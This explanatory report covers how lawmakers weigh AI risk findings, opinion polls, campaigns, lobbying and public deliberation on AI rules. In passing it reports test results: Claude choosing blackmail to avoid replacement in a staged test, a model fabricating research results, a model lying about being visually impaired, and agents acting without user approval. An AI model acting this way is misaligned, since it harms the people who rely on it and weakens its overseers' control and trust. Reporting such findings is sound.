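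Experts disagree about technical risks, and legislators may be tempted to pick the expert who suits them. But some disagreements shrink when people look at the same evidence. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together once the forecasters had seen the trial's results and each other's estimates. Agreement doesn't prove that the forecasts are right, since people also converge by copying each other. Still, a committee could learn a lot by asking opposing witnesses which result would change their minds.

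### Are the warnings just marketing?

Some people distrust these findings because the companies themselves publish many of them. A warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and it can make the company look responsible and support rules that hurt its rivals. In his testimony, for example, Clark described the blackmail test of Anthropic's own model and said that the problem was manageable in America but not in China. He used this to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China, more federal testing of AI and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies. Anthropic stood to gain commercially from at least the export controls, which could hold back its competitors, and the faster adoption, which could lead agencies to buy more American AI.

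Other facts don't fit the marketing theory well. Few businesses want an assistant that might blackmail their staff, and Anthropic could have kept the test to itself. It also published Apollo's advice against releasing the early version. Some warnings don't make the product sound impressive. OpenAI disclosed that in a simulation based on real coding tasks from its employees, Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of tasks. OpenAI's examples included making up research results. OpenAI called the absolute number low, while Transformer pointed out that this is 1 task in 400. Someone who gave Sol 20 tasks a day would encounter such behaviour about every 20 days. OpenAI also advised supervising the model, which undermines one of the main reasons to buy it.

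A company's motives are probably mixed, and it may sincerely believe a warning that also helps it. Suspicion about those motives justifies examining which findings the company emphasises and what it asks for afterwards. It's a poor reason to reject the result itself, particularly when outsiders can repeat the test on other companies' models. Anyone who is suspicious of warnings should also be suspicious of reassurances, because a company has an even more obvious interest in people believing that its product is safe.

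### Who explains the science to legislators?

Congress used to have its own experts for this kind of work. The Office of Technology Assessment opened in the 1970s and wrote detailed studies of technical questions for congressional committees, under a board divided equally between the two parties. It set out policy options without choosing between them. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, when the new Republican majority was cutting costs. Critics had also complained that its studies took too long, which would be a bigger problem now, since four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of the biology trial.

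The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has taken over part of the role. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team, which publishes full assessments and two-page explainers. The office's investigators are used to demanding records from government agencies but have much less power over a private AI company.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, writes briefings for MPs and peers, usually about four pages long, which outside experts review before publication. That is enough space to describe the conditions under which a model was tested, so readers don't have to rely on a witness remembering to mention them. But the office summarises existing research and doesn't test models, so it can't supply facts that developers have withheld.

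The International AI Safety Report is an attempt to do something similar for many governments at once. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, chairs the project, which brings together around a hundred experts. Its second full edition came out in February 2026. The experts describe where they disagree and don't recommend particular policies, so politicians of different parties can use the report. An annual report can't keep up with every new model, so the project has also published shorter updates between editions.

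None of these bodies could have sat beside Dunn and told him that Claude had been left with only two options. That is the job of a member's own staff, who may have an hour to prepare and no technical background.

There is little systematic evidence on how well legislators understand technical risk findings. Clips of their embarrassing questions aren't a fair sample, because the embarrassing ones are the most widely shared. Better evidence comes from a survey for the Royal Statistical Society, published in 2022, which asked about a hundred British MPs for the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses. Just over half correctly answered 25%, up from 40% of MPs a decade earlier. The survey wasn't about AI and doesn't show that MPs are worse at probability than their voters. But an MP who can't combine two coin tosses will probably struggle to interpret a rate of 84% that applies only within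 one scenario.

The researcher writing for METR observed that messy evidence is hard to reconcile with policymakers' demands for a clear yes or no. Krishnamoorthi's exchange with Clark suggests that the format is partly to blame, since each committee member had five minutes. A member who wants to understand a number could use that time to ask what the test involved, what the comparison group did and how often the result occurred.

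### What helps people understand a risk?

Critics of AI coverage often object to words that make models sound human, such as "blackmail" or "thinks". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such words affect readers' views. Most of the 815 American participants read articles about AI that used either human-like or drier language. Participants answered questions before and afterwards about topics such as loss of control, jobs and safety testing. The wording made little or no difference to most answers. Seeing such language every day for years could have larger effects, which a single session can't measure.

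A separate group of 97 people read articles warning explicitly of catastrophe. They came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make it safe. The evidence for the first change was overwhelming. For the second, the data were about 37 times as probable if confidence had changed as if it hadn't. However, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, and compared this group only with its own earlier answers. Some of the apparent loss of confidence may therefore come from the questions. The study also did not measure whether people's opinions became more accurate.

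The information in an article seems to matter more than how human the model sounds. An editor probably achieves more by adding that the engineer was fictional than by replacing "blackmailed" with "generated coercive text".

Research on other subjects suggests that people can cope with uncertainty expressed in numbers. In experiments published in 2020, the psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues gave readers figures on topics such as unemployment and migration. Adding a numerical range reduced trust in the figure only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. This supports printing "1.4 times, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62" in full, though a range that wide may be harder to take in than those tested.

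Vague words also make risk findings hard to debate. The UN climate panel uses "very likely" to mean a chance above 90%, but a 2009 study by David Budescu and his colleagues found that many readers took it to mean a much lower chance. Readers understood the phrase better when the number appeared beside it. They could misread Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment risk in the same way.

These experiments support giving ranges and putting numbers next to words like "low". They don't directly test keeping the condition in the same sentence as the result, which would have helped most with the blackmail story. A headline could have read, "Claude chose blackmail in 84% of runs of a staged test that left it no other way to avoid replacement." This is longer and duller than the headlines that ran, but a legislator who remembered only that sentence would have understood the finding fairly well.

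## What do opinion polls, campaigns and lobbying tell lawmakers?

Surveys in the US, Britain and Australia nearly all find that most people want stricter rules on AI. Polls are less helpful to a lawmaker choosing between particular rules, because people's answers change with the alternatives they are given. Lawmakers also hear from campaigners, who represent people concerned enough to write to their representatives, and from companies that can pay for lobbyists and election advertising.

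### What the best surveys found

The most reliable polls use probability panels, whose members the pollster recruits at random. Opt-in panels are cheaper, but their members volunteered to take surveys and may differ from everyone else in ways that weighting can't correct.

Three American surveys used probability panels. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) report what people think of AI's pace, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers regulation. Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports a British survey. The Australian figure comes from Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) and deserves more caution because a campaign sponsored the report.

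| Survey and sponsor | Sample and date | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, for itself | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Labow, for the Associated Press and NORC | 2,140 US adults, September 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% |
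| Annenberg Public Policy Center, University of Pennsylvania | 1,320 US adults, June–July 2026 | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute | 3,513 UK residents, November 2024 | Would laws and regulation make you more comfortable with AI? | Yes 72%, up from 62% in 2023 |
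| Minderoo, a philanthropic foundation | Australians, February 2026 | Minimal rules or strict rules, with no middle option? | Strict rules 69% |

These views are not new. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited, more concerned or equally both. Soon after ChatGPT came out, the "more concerned" share jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It was 52% again in June 2026. Concern is lower in many other countries, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). But 70% of people surveyed across 47 countries thought AI needed regulation, according to a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG.

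Polls also show lawmakers who the public thinks should check safety claims. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). In Britain, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers (CIR Magazine, *Public support independent AI regulation*). The Ada Lovelace Institute published that result in December 2025, a day after the technology minister had more or less ruled out a general AI bill (Hersey, 2025, *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*). The institute argues for binding rules, but its British survey of November 2024 used a sound method.

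### Two questions about slowing down

| | Gallup, 2025 | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the US to lead in AI | The institute itself, which promotes AI safety policy |
| The slower option | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe |
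| The other option | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules | Require companies to meet safety and security standards |
| Chose the slower option | 80% | 21% |
| Chose the other option | 9% | 66% |

A campaigner could truthfully say that 80% of Americans would accept slower AI development, and a lobbyist that only 21% want to stop it, because the Gallup and AI Policy Institute polls behind these figures asked different questions. Gallup presented delay as a consequence of something popular, and some people may have chosen it because they worry about their personal data. The AI Policy Institute offered a ban alongside a milder way to get safety.

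The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also found that support for the same ban rose to 63%, a swing of 42 points, when the only alternative was no regulation. The poll of 1,007 likely voters had a margin of error of 4.2 points, which accounts for random sampling error but not for the effects of question wording.

The institute's other options were also loaded. It described the standards as preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, and "no regulation" as leaving users with all responsibility for illegal activity. It's not surprising that standards won by 78% to 8%. But at least 59% supported federal oversight in all eight of the institute's framings, so majority support doesn't depend on one loaded question.

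Offering a "not sure" option can also affect poll results. Similar shares of people told Pew and AP-NORC that AI was moving too quickly. But the AP-NORC results list no "not sure" answer, and more people said "about right" or "too slow" than in the Pew poll. Some people without a firm view probably picked one of these answers, although the seven months between the polls may also have contributed to the difference.

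Both sides of the dispute over whether Congress should override state AI laws can cite a poll. In Annenberg's February–March survey, 52% thought the federal government should take the lead on regulation, 15% preferred the states and 33% were unsure. The AI Policy Institute found that only 16% would bar states from regulating AI. These views are compatible, since someone can want Congress to lead but want the states to act until it does.

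Campaigners often quote such figures without the alternatives. In April 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen circulated a memo citing an August 2023 poll in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down (Public Citizen, 2026).

### How much do voters care?

Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that nearly eight in ten registered voters told Fox News AI regulation was extremely or very urgent. This is weak evidence that they would base their vote on it, because people can call any number of issues urgent without choosing between them. A better test is to ask people to name the most important problem facing the country without suggesting any answers.

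People who want regulation may also be thinking of something other than frontier safety. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults in October 2026, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs and 33% that it would cause human extinction. A law about testing for biological weapons would not help people who expect to lose their jobs to AI.

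Local effects seem to move voters more. Between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026, opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 12 points, while the share wanting more regulation rose by less than 3 points. That smaller rise could be chance. Data centres also became an issue in close races in Ohio and Michigan, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*.

Neither American party has much of an advantage in public trust on AI. In the October poll, 26% trusted the Democrats more, 19% trusted the Republicans more and 49% trusted neither. Party loyalty still affects some answers. Pew found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency changed parties between the two surveys, so people may have been judging the president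 as much as the regulators.

### PauseAI's letter about Google DeepMind

Unlike polls, campaigns can tell lawmakers about a specific failure. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and to explain what part outsiders played in testing. In March 2025 Google released what it called an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. It published a short report about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April.

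PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause in training the most powerful models, protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. According to TIME, the group published an open letter on August 29 in which 60 MPs and peers, including former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul promise. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

The Seoul text set no deadline for these reports, so Google could argue that it broke no promise by publishing late. But a safety report is most useful before people start using a model, and they were already using this one.

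When Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published safety documents at launch and said AISI had received early access. This was close to what the campaigners had asked for. The letter may have helped, but nobody can say how much, because by then Google had also signed the EU's code of practice and California had passed SB 53.

PauseAI had clearer success in getting MPs to listen. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety on December 10, 2025. He thanked two PauseAI staff for helping him prepare and urged every MP to read the group's briefing, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025). The debate could not end in a vote, and Chi Onwurah told MPs that the technology secretary had not committed to an AI bill.

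MPs who rely on outside help also need to check what they are told. Mohamed described an AI that had lied to a human by claiming to be visually impaired, but he didn't mention that this happened in a test in which researchers helped the model carry out its task.

### ControlAI and the Sobel bill

ControlAI, a nonprofit founded by Andrea Miotti, campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and could escape human control. It briefs politicians and gives citizens an online tool for writing to their representatives. According to The Guardian, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems by December 2025.

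The campaign's demand also became more specific in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Signatories ranged from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The institute's own poll that month found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

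On September 8, 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence in Britain and require the government to promote an international ban. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, calls it ControlAI's bill and the first such bill in the world. He writes that three days after Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic, over 70 parliamentarians (roughly one in twenty members of the two Houses) publicly urged Andy Burnham to adopt the bill.

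ControlAI took its demand from emails and briefings to a bill before Parliament, which few campaigns manage. But a backbencher's bill seldom becomes law unless the government makes time for it, and Burnham's November proposals centred on an international agreement.

ControlAI has also shared a draft with congressional offices in Washington. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their own bill for a ban on September 23, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance in a Republican Congress. Sanders has since urged the new Democratic majority to take it up, according to Common Dreams.

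### What the industry spends

US law requires companies to report what they spend on federal lobbying. For 2025, Meta reported about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each, up from about $1.8 million for OpenAI and $0.7 million for Anthropic in 2024. These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on, so they don't show how much was spent on lobbying about safety rules. Britain doesn't require companies to publish their lobbying costs.

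Much more money goes into elections, mainly through super PACs. These committees can spend unlimited sums supporting or attacking candidates as long as they don't coordinate with a campaign.

| Group | Main backers | What it wants | Money announced by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | A single national standard instead of state laws | $125 million raised in 2025 |
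| Meta's own committees | Meta | State politicians who favour the AI industry | $65 million planned |
| Public First and allied committees | Anthropic, which gave $20 million | Candidates who support AI safeguards | $50 million target |

The amounts come from press reports and the groups' announcements, and they mix money raised with money planned. They also predate most of the spending on the November elections. Super PACs must name their donors, but some of these groups also work through nonprofits that don't have to.

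Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. One of its ads attacked him over his former job at Palantir, whose software immigration officers use. If the group had thought voters wanted less AI regulation, it could have attacked him for the Act instead.

Anthropic's donation shows that the industry is divided, but it doesn't make the campaign for safety rules a citizens' movement. A candidate who supports safety rules may now owe something to a company that those rules would cover. Many people are already suspicious of the industry's part in making rules. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 43% of 1,690 adults thought industry-drafted regulations were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public.

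### Should lawmakers follow the majority?

A large majority of Americans, drawn from both parties, has supported AI regulation for years. In Annenberg's June–July survey, 63% of heavy AI users thought the government had done too little to regulate the technology, compared with 71% of non-users. If a legislature ignores this majority for long while companies spend tens of millions of dollars on elections, it will have trouble persuading voters that it works for them.

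Critics can reply that most of these people know little about AI policy. In March 2026, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI. In Australia, only 9% had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or its national AI plan. Opinions also shift. When Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, four months apart, the correlation between their answers on AI's likely effect on the country was 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to others, and 0 that the earlier answers did not help predict the later ones. People's views are therefore fairly stable, but many could still change their minds, as some do after deliberation.

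Lawmakers can take public demand for AI safety checks seriously even when most people don't know the technical details. Few airline passengers could set a safety limit for metal fatigue in a wing, but they are entitled to want an independent inspection of the aircraft. Polls give lawmakers good grounds to require outside checks on AI developers and to give somebody the power to act on the results.

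Polls are a much weaker basis for a ban. The 21% who preferred a ban to mandatory standards were considering one on anything more powerful than today's systems, which goes further than Sobel's bill. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. That is closer to the October 2025 statement, but people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, and this one didn't offer an alternative or mention any drawbacks.

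Even 82% support wouldn't help a drafter define superintelligence. The Sanders–Casar bill covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Polling voters can't establish whether it does, because that depends on tests and on what "exceeds" means.

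## What happened when ordinary people were asked about AI safety?

A poll records what people think before they have learned much about a subject or heard anyone disagree with them. Since 2023 AI companies, universities, governments and campaigners have tried methods that require more from participants. Members of the public have written rules for chatbots, ranked models' answers and spent weekends questioning experts. Some of this work changed how models behave, but none of the exercises described here asked people whether a company should train or release a particular model.

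### Four ways of asking

The simplest method is an open consultation, in which an organisation publishes a question and anyone may answer. It is cheap to run and often brings in expert knowledge. But respondents choose themselves, so a thousand replies may come from one well-organised campaign.

In online statement voting, participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. The best-known tool is Polis, an open-source program that groups participants by how they vote and looks for statements that every group likes. The Taiwanese project vTaiwan uses it to inform government action (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Thousands of people can take part, but they respond to one sentence at a time and never have to defend an opinion to someone who disagrees.

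Deliberative polling measures opinion before and after discussion. James Fishkin, who now directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed it in the late 1980s, according to Democracy Technologies. A random sample of people fill in a questionnaire, read a briefing, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer the same questions again. The organisers report how the answers changed, and participants don't have to agree on anything.

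Members of a citizens' assembly have to produce joint recommendations. Organisers select them by lot (sortition), usually with adjustments so that the group resembles the population. An assembly typically meets over several weekends. A smaller version is often called a citizens' jury.

### From invitation to recommendation

Suppose a government wants an assembly of 100 people to consider what checks AI developers should face. It first has to write the question, and the wording determines much of what the assembly will discuss. "How can Britain get the most out of AI?" would lead to a very different discussion from "What should a company have to prove before it releases a model?"

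The organisers then post invitations to, say, 20,000 random addresses. If 4% reply, that gives 800 volunteers, who will probably be older, better educated and keener on politics than their neighbours. A second lottery picks 100 of them, with quotas for traits such as age, sex, region and education. The quotas correct the imbalances that the organisers measure, but all 100 are still people who chose to volunteer. Paying members and covering their childcare brings in some who would otherwise refuse.

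The organisers usually choose the evidence too. They write the briefing and pick the speakers, with help from an advisory group that ought to include people who disagree with each other. A sponsor could influence the result through these choices without anyone in the room noticing. Members might never learn how much METR had to leave out of its published reviews if they heard only from developers, or what patients lose when a useful model arrives late if they heard only from campaigners. It helps if the organisers publish all the material and let members call their own witnesses.

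Members discuss the evidence in small groups, with facilitators who stop the most talkative from taking over. They draft recommendations, amend them and vote, and a recommendation often needs well over half the votes to pass. The report goes to whoever commissioned the assembly. A good commissioner promises in advance to answer each recommendation by a set date, because otherwise it can ignore them.

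### How Polis scores agreement

Polis ranks statements by group-informed consensus, a score that rewards support in every group. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the method. For each group, divide the number of agreements plus one by the number of votes plus two. Then multiply the results together:

Score = (agreements in group A + 1) ÷ (votes in group A + 2) × (agreements in group B + 1) ÷ (votes in group B + 2)

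The added one and two make the estimate a half when nobody has voted and have little effect once a group has cast many votes.

Imagine that 120 people vote on rules for a chatbot, and that Polis sorts them into a group of 100 and a group of 20. Everyone votes on both of these statements:

| Statement | Agree, group of 100 | Agree, group of 20 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI should refuse to discuss politics" | 90 | 4 | 94 | 0.20 |
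| "The AI should say when it is unsure" | 70 | 15 | 85 | 0.51 |

The politics rule has more supporters in total, 94 to 85, but it scores only 91/102 × 5/22, or about 0.20, because four-fifths of the smaller group did not support it. The rule about uncertainty scores 71/102 × 16/22, or about 0.51. This scoring lets the group of 20 defeat a statement that the majority strongly supports, which it could hardly do in an ordinary vote.

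This protects minorities, though only those the program detects. The Computational Democracy Project warns that the score can vary a great deal depending on how the software divides people into groups. Scores also fall as the number of groups rises. A statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.51 with three. The highest-scoring statements are often bland. Nearly everyone wants an AI to be honest and respectful, but far fewer agree on what it should do when honesty would hurt somebody.

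### Anthropic's thousand Americans

By 2023 Anthropic was already training its Claude models with a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing between possible answers. That year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to help govern technology, used Polis to have 1,002 American adults write a constitution for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

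The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. To get them started, the researchers supplied 21 examples, seven of which came directly from ideas in Anthropic's constitution. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They then took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's version, which put the cut-off at 0.723. Polis had found two groups, so a statement equally popular in both needed about 85% support in each. Neither of the imaginary rules above would have qualified.

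About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and tended to say what an AI should do rather than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained two models that were identical except for the constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions they tested and did about equally well at language and maths. When they asked whether the moon landing was faked, this model explained at length why the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution declined to answer.

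The researchers could not directly measure whether either model followed its principles. They also didn't ask participants what should happen when two principles conflict, and left that to the model.

Their choice of participants is also open to criticism. They screened out anyone with no familiarity with generative AI, because an earlier trial without the filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT at the time, so the filter may have excluded a large minority, including people whom AI could affect even if they never chose to use it.

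Removing "irrelevant" statements narrowed the agenda further. Huang and colleagues dropped "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no means of reporting anything, which was sensible for their purpose. But the Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, points to another statement in the published results, that AI "should be controlled and have limits". The institute takes such vague statements as a sign that the organisers gave people too little context. Perhaps, instead, some participants wanted to comment on the people who run AI, but the exercise only allowed rules about what a chatbot says.

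The exercise had a small effect on a real product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it credited the research with one new principle, on respect for disability rights. By contrast, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the much longer constitution of January 2026, lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models among its authors. Its acknowledgements thank colleagues and external reviewers but mention no public process.

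### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams around the world to experiment with ways of consulting the public about AI behaviour, in a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. The teams' ideas ranged from deliberative polling to groups of residents looking for a model's faults. OpenAI said the experiments were not, for the time being, meant to bind its decisions. In the same year it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to ask about a thousand Americans which risks from AI most needed attention, though they were not asked to decide anything about a particular model.

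OpenAI's next large exercise dealt with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the US, ranked four possible answers to each prompt on a sensitive subject and explained their choice. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

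The 80% figure is less reassuring than it looks. OpenAI chose the prompts. It had also previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which could have made the model's rankings more like the public's. The study included only people who could read English.

Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or practicality. One worry was that more permissive rules might allow mass manipulation, which someone ranking a single answer would have had no reason to consider. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether participants would have thought the proposals reflected their views.

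OpenAI added that it would be less likely to adopt changes higher up its hierarchy of instructions, especially at the "platform" level. Neither users nor businesses building on the model can override platform-level rules, which include the main safety limits. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that matter most for catastrophic risk. There may be good reasons for that, since a rule against helping to make nerve gas should not depend on a survey, but it limits what the exercise can show about public control of safety.

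### Meta's and Stanford's forums

Meta has worked with Stanford on a series of deliberative polls. In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. A year later another group discussed AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) records that one of their questions was "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?" This wording assumes that agents should provide such experiences, so a participant who disagreed would have had to reject the question.

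In November 2025 Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for an Industry-Wide Forum. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not take part. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from the United States and India deliberated online. Academics and nonprofits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance, and some answered participants' questions. Their involvement is a safeguard when companies are paying attention to the result.

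Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk, repetitive jobs but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to risky uses if the user had to approve each action first. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants in both countries wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing from someone's language or location.

The wish for human approval matters for safety because OpenAI's agents caused so much trouble in 2026 by acting without it. But the companies' published replies contain few commitments. Joelle Pineau of Cohere said the results underscored the importance of what her company already focused on, and Meta's Rob Sherman praised collaboration. Neither named anything their company would do differently. Stanford said more companies would join another forum later in 2026.

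### Does deliberation change people's minds?

Public forums on AI do shift participants' opinions, though often by less than their supporters hope. Among 393 Americans at Meta's 2023 forum, the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, according to NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*. That is a net change of about 18 people.

People came to view AI more positively at an event arranged by an AI company. They may have learned something true that made them less worried, or the briefing may have been too favourable to AI. The percentages would look the same either way, so it matters who checked the material.

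Events outside a deliberation can also change participants' opinions. Suppose support for a rule rises from 50% to 58% among participants while the news is full of AI accidents. If it also rises from 50% to 55% in a similar group that never met, deliberation probably caused only about three points of the change. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll that allowed for this by comparing 254 participants with 340 people who did not deliberate. The participants considered the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which deals with algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical treatment, so the results have little bearing on frontier models.

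The best-known evidence comes from outside AI. In 2019, about 500 American voters spent a long weekend at an event called America in One Room, discussing immigration, health care and other divisive subjects. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most, and a control group did not move in the same way. This suggests that people can deliberate usefully about subjects that divide the parties. It doesn't show that their new opinions were right, or that a weekend is long enough to understand a safety case.

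People's comments about AI agents may be more useful than the size of any shift in opinion. An ordinary poll might have reported that most people oppose letting AI handle their money. After discussion, people could say what would change their minds, and a company or regulator can act on that.

### Exercises by governments and civic groups

Taiwan has the strongest claim to have turned deliberation into law. In March 2024 its Ministry of Digital Affairs texted 200,000 random phone numbers and brought about 450 people together online for an Alignment Assembly. They discussed how platforms should deal with false information and scams, including AI-generated advertisements that used celebrities' faces. That July, parliament passed an anti-fraud law requiring platforms to check who pays for advertisements. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time of the assembly, has credited it with shaping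 the law. Ministers already wanted to act on fraud, so a similar law might have passed anyway, but the assembly took up a subject the government could act on, and the timing was right.

Belgium's timing was worse. While it held the presidency of the Council of the EU in early 2024, it brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to discuss their hopes and fears about AI in Europe. EU negotiators had already agreed the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could still comment on how Europe should apply the Act but was too late to influence its requirements for developers.

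Some of the most useful public dialogues in Britain have addressed narrow questions. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office helped to commission two citizens' juries of 18 people each, who spent five days considering whether an AI system should explain its decisions if that made it less accurate. The jurors generally preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes, but gave more weight to explanations in recruitment and criminal justice because people may want to challenge the result. The regulator drew on their reasoning in guidance for organisations that use AI. The jurors needed to understand what the people affected would lose under each option, but not how the systems worked.

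Four years later, Connected by Data (2026), a British group that campaigns for communities to have more say over data and AI, tried to involve the public more closely in frontier AI safety. It ran a People's Panel of 11 members of the public during the week of the government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. The panel attended fringe events and wrote recommendations, but its members were not delegates at the summit, and neither the governments nor the companies there had agreed to respond to the panel.

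More recently, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* combined deliberative research with polls, surveys and an open call for evidence. Public views on AI in healthcare could reach Britain's medicines regulator, which already decides what medical devices may go on sale. No British regulator has similar power over the release of a general-purpose frontier model.

The European Commission has held a larger panel, on democratic resilience. About 150 people from all 27 member states met three times over three months and made 23 recommendations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. AI was one of many topics, along with safer social media, civic education and inequality. The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work, which is a weaker commitment than promising a reply to each one.

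The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make public deliberation part of international AI governance, had many supporters by September 2026 but had not yet produced public verdicts, and the campaigners were still designing a toolkit for local assemblies. One supporter is the Global Citizens' Assembly, which gathers people by lot from many countries, but its latest round was on climate and food. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks the organisers of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI and of the 2027 AI summit in Geneva to create "docking points", places in the official process where negotiators must hear and consider what assemblies have concluded. Connected by Data launched the paper in Geneva in the summer of 2026, along with a collection of more than 80 case studies.

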